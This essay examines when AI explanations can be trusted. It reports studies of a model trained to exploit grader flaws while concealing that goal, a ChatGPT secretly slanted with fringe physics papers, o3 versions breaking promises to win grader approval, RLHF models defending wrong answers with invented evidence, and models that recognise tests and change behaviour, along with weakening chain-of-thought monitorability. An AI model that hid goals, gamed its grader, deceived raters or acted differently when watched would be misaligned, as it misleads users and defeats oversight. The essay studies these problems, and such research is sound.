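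In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers at Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and had penalised for mentioning this. One flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model tended not to reveal its goal when asked, but a feature for the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, and in only one when the chat format was removed. Suppressing such features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. However, the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and finding an unknown one would be harder.

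The researchers' method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even these explanations are incomplete. In the cosine example, the researchers could trace how the model worked backwards from the user's answer, but not why it paid attention to that answer.

Unlike methods that look inside a model, prediction tests work on thousands of cases and on models whose weights are secret, but they show only what a model does. Researchers could sensibly use these tests to find suspicious explanations and then look inside the model at those cases. For the trolley problem, they could suppress the features that represent the victims' sex and see whether GPT-5.2 then follows its principle. Only OpenAI has the weights needed to run that experiment.

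## What can go wrong when no one can inspect how an explanation was produced?

Someone can slant the sources a model uses, or training can teach it to seek approval, and readers may see no sign of either in the text. Models also make many of the same mistakes, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Readers who have time can catch false statements by checking the content, but this does little against a one-sided selection of true ones. People can't fully explain their own reasoning either, but we usually know more about a human expert's record, motives and responsibilities than a model's.

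### Slanted sources

The fine structure constant, about 1/137, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it very precisely, but no accepted theory predicts its value. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up a version of ChatGPT that tells users an accepted theory does predict it.

Two physicists on the team chose twenty papers from viXra, a website for papers outside the scientific mainstream. Ten were about the constant and ten about gravitational waves, and choosing each set took about ten hours. The team then uploaded each set to a customised ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They didn't retrain the model, and a new user would see no sign of the changes.

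Two experts gave each answer to eleven questions a mark out of 10 for correctness. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the customised versions between 0 and 2. The researchers expect that lay readers wouldn't notice anything wrong, and say the non-physicists on the team couldn't have, but they didn't test any lay readers.

A careful reader could have found several problems in the full answer about the fine structure constant. It lists at least nine rival derivations, based on packed spheres, knots in spacetime, chaos theory and other ideas, as if they all supported one conclusion. One predicts that 1 divided by the constant is 136.85, but the measured value is 137.036. The answer also names the authors and years of several papers, despite the instruction about references, so a reader could look up where they appeared.

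The slant is harder to spot in the answers about gravitational waves. Asked whether the American observatory LIGO has detected them, the customised model answers yes, but reinterprets the signals as waves in a field or in the vacuum, not in spacetime itself. A reader who checked only whether LIGO had detected gravitational waves would confirm that it had, and could miss the reinterpretation.

Asking ordinary ChatGPT the same question would also have exposed the slant, because the team had changed only their own versions. A second model would help less if the slant came from text that many developers train on. Collins and colleagues suggest that a shift in online discussion of a contested subject could cause such a slant, but they demonstrated only deliberate slanting.

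Physicists rarely need such checks because they know which papers to ignore. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne discuss a 2014 study in which scientists explained how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. Collins and colleagues think scientists learn this judgement mostly by talking to each other. A lay reader can't do that, but can at least ask where a claim was published and whether other specialists accept it.

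### Seeking approval

During training, a person or program, called the grader, scores a model's outputs. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader.

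Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy of each version on documents claiming the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

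| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have broken the promise more often in the second column. Both versions broke it less often there, and the difference was much larger for the later version. The researchers also found a growing tendency to side with the grader across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied among tests.

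OpenAI never released these versions, and safety training might have made them less likely to aim for the grader's approval. The tests also didn't involve explanations, but the same pressure could affect explanations because some parts are easier to grade than others. Suppose a model explains why a bridge collapsed, and the grader can check the date and the load but not the cause. Training then rewards the model for a correct date and load, and for any cause that sounds right. A reader who knows no more than the grader would miss the same errors.

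Researchers disagree about whether training on human approval has already had this effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer questions about stories and to argue for its answers. In one version, the reward came from a second model that imitated the preferences of chatbot users. Human raters had three minutes to judge each answer. They approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after its training than before, though the answers were hardly more accurate. They accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers, up from 47 per cent. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence.

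But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious faults in the training setup. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues restored the text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They re-ran only one version of the experiment and didn't repeat the part with human raters. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

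The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but it shows what can happen when neither the model nor its grader has the information needed to find the truth. The model can't become more accurate, so it can earn higher rewards only by becoming more convincing. Something similar could happen when a grader with no knowledge of a subject scores a model's explanations of it.

The raters in this study could have caught many of the wrong answers by checking the content against the full stories, which they had. But the stories were typically several thousand words long, and few people can read that much in three minutes.

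### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They told the models to argue for a position and measured how far people's opinions moved. They also used models to check 466,769 of the claims from these conversations, and compared a sample of the results with professional fact-checkers' judgements.

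The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to give people lots of facts and evidence. It was 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made some models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies.

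The researchers also estimated which combinations of model, training and instructions would be most persuasive. The last row of the table is the product of the first two.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. More likely, models make more errors when they have to come up with more facts, and people are persuaded by the number of facts. Checking 22 claims at two minutes each would take 44 minutes, but the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

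*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The models still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further. The models' replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' typical length and speed in a follow-up, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

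The models' lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. This is worrying because people usually ask for an explanation when they don't know much about a subject.

The models in both studies had instructions to persuade. Someone who asks a chatbot how rent control works would normally get a more balanced answer. But a company or a political campaign can add such instructions to its own chatbot without users knowing, as Collins and colleagues did with the fringe papers. Careful checking would catch false claims about rent control, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot had mentioned only the studies that suited its owner.

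Readers can ask a chatbot to make its case in, say, 50 words. They would have fewer claims to check, and the debating experiment suggests that the shorter answer would also be less persuasive. However, the experiment limited the model's speed as well as the length of its replies, so the benefit of shorter replies alone is unclear.

### The same mistake everywhere

A popular model can give the same wrong explanation to millions of people, and they won't discover the mistake by comparing answers. Asking a different model is a good check only if the two models make different mistakes.

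In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

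Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of such questions right. The table compares independent errors with shared ones. For shared errors, suppose also that when one model is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 70% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 1.3% | 6% |
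| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 2% | 8% |

Agreement is useful in both cases, because each model alone is wrong 20 per cent of the time. But a reader who assumes the errors are independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of four.

Shared errors also affect research. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, partly because it marks mistakes it would also make as correct. Many studies of explanations use models as judges, so their scores may be too high for the same reason.

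Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model answer the same 50 questions, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. If *n* sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4. Together they answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2 per cent achieved by a single copy.

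Models from different companies may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. But this probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because three people who independently give an event a 20 per cent chance will all miss by the same amount if it happens.

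Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, also points out that two models that get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts, even if neither influenced the other. Whether models agree "too much" therefore depends on what we compare them with. A reader who only wants to know whether to believe an answer doesn't need to settle this, because a shared error is just as misleading whether it comes from similar training or from a hard question.

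Checking an explanation's content can catch mistakes that models share, as long as the evidence doesn't come from another model. A tenant can read her lease, and a borrower can recalculate his loan payments. An article that a model wrote isn't an independent source, even if many other models agree with it.

### When oversight gets harder

Readers who can't check an explanation have to hope that someone else can examine the model. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls this monitorability, meaning how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

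UK AISI expects monitoring to get harder. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a May 2026 report that drew on interviews with 25 experts. The report concludes that current methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on features that may not last. For example, developers can read many models' chains of thought, but future models may do more of their reasoning internally. The experts disagreed about how likely this is.

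*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) describes more than twenty ways monitoring could get worse. One has already begun, as models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Methods that examine a model's internal activity aren't yet good enough to make up for such losses. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the features that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

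OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly found that several ways of improving models also make them better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning and at controlling what their written reasoning looks like. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

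These reports are mainly about AI systems that act on their own, but the same losses would affect explanations. A developer that can't detect approval-seeking in a model before release can't warn users about it. Checking an explanation's content doesn't require monitoring the model, but it can't replace monitoring when the question is about the model itself, such as why it refused a loan.

### Human experts are opaque too

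A sceptic could reply that we already trust people whose thinking nobody can inspect. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

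Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. They concluded that people often work out a plausible reason instead of observing the real one. Language models may do something similar, since one model's explanation can help predict a second model's answers almost as well as the second model's own explanation can.

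The sceptic is right that opacity alone isn't a good reason to reject an explanation. But we trust a pharmacist because she has qualifications, a licence she can lose, and an employer who hears about her mistakes, not because she can describe her thought processes. We also have some idea of what might make her mislead us. If she earned a commission on one brand, we would take her praise of it less seriously.

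Collins and colleagues point out that people normally judge a scientific claim partly by who made it and where it comes from. Even scientists cannot test everything they rely on.

Models have some of the same safeguards. Developers test them on thousands of questions, which is more testing than most pharmacists get. Companies also have reputations to protect and can face lawsuits. Human experts' records can also be hard to see. Law students, for example, can't easily tell which professors give answers that other professors would flag as harmful.

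A more important difference is that a model's record may not apply to the version someone is using. The physics experts gave GPT-5.1 high marks in its ordinary form and almost none after Collins and colleagues gave it ten bad papers and some instructions. Updates can also change a model's accuracy. In the first of the persuasion studies, the share of claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. A pharmacist with a good twenty-year record is unlikely to change that much in seven months, and even less likely to do so because someone gave her ten bad papers.

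We also understand less about what drives a model's behaviour. We know that training rewards models for gaining approval, but Højmark and colleagues had to train special copies of o3 to find out how much that affected o3's behaviour.

### When is a good record enough?

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that we can be justified in trusting a computer simulation even if nobody can follow how it reached its result, as long as it reliably gives trustworthy results. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the simulation against theory and observation, checking that its results survive small changes in its assumptions, looking at how similar methods have performed, and asking experts.

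The argument also applies to language models. If specialists have checked a model's explanations for thousands of questions like yours and found them correct, you have a reason to believe its next explanation, even if you can't check it and nobody knows how the model produced it.

Critics can object that a good record is not enough when errors are rare, harmful or strategic. Rare errors are hard to measure. If a model makes no serious mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would still have a perfect record about 5 per cent of the time. Even a small error rate may be unacceptable if each mistake does enough harm.

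Strategic errors are worse, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can have a perfect test record without being reliable. In an example published by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had to choose between pleasing its user and pleasing its grader. It recognised the choice as a test and sided with the user. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how common such behaviour is, but it shows why good behaviour in a test may not predict what a model will do elsewhere.

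A home baker asks a language model why her bread is so dense and gets the explanation that she didn't let the dough rise long enough. If the model is usually right about baking, a reliabilist would say that she is justified in believing it. A critic has little reason to disagree, because a mistake would ruin only a loaf and nobody has an obvious motive to mislead her. She can also let the next batch rise an hour longer, and if the bread is still dense, she has good evidence that the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

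Suppose a hospital wants a model to explain to patients which medicines they can safely take with a blood thinner. Pharmacists check 1,000 of its explanations, chosen at random, and find no dangerous mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If 100,000 patients use the model each year, up to 300 could get dangerous advice. To be confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the pharmacists would have to check about 300,000 explanations and find no dangerous mistakes.

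Even a perfect test record would be enough only if the test cases were typical of later ones. The company that runs the model might also sell one of the medicines, and after the test it could instruct the model to play down that medicine's risks. The hospital's test results would then no longer apply to the system its patients use.

A reliabilist could still reject the hospital's plan, because Durán and Formanek's view requires good evidence of reliability, and a record of 1,000 cases may be too short when mistakes can kill people. The two sides therefore disagree less about this hospital than about whether longer testing could ever be enough. A reliabilist could accept the model after enough realistic tests, as long as the hospital made sure nobody changed it afterwards. A critic who worries about strategic errors would still want to know how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a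 test.

The hospital could also have a pharmacist check each explanation against an independent list of drug interactions before a patient sees it. It would then rely mainly on the pharmacist and the list, and much less on the model's record. Both can be wrong, but the pharmacist is accountable for her work, and changing the model's instructions wouldn't change the list. The check would take staff time, though, and some patients might get their explanation late or not at all.
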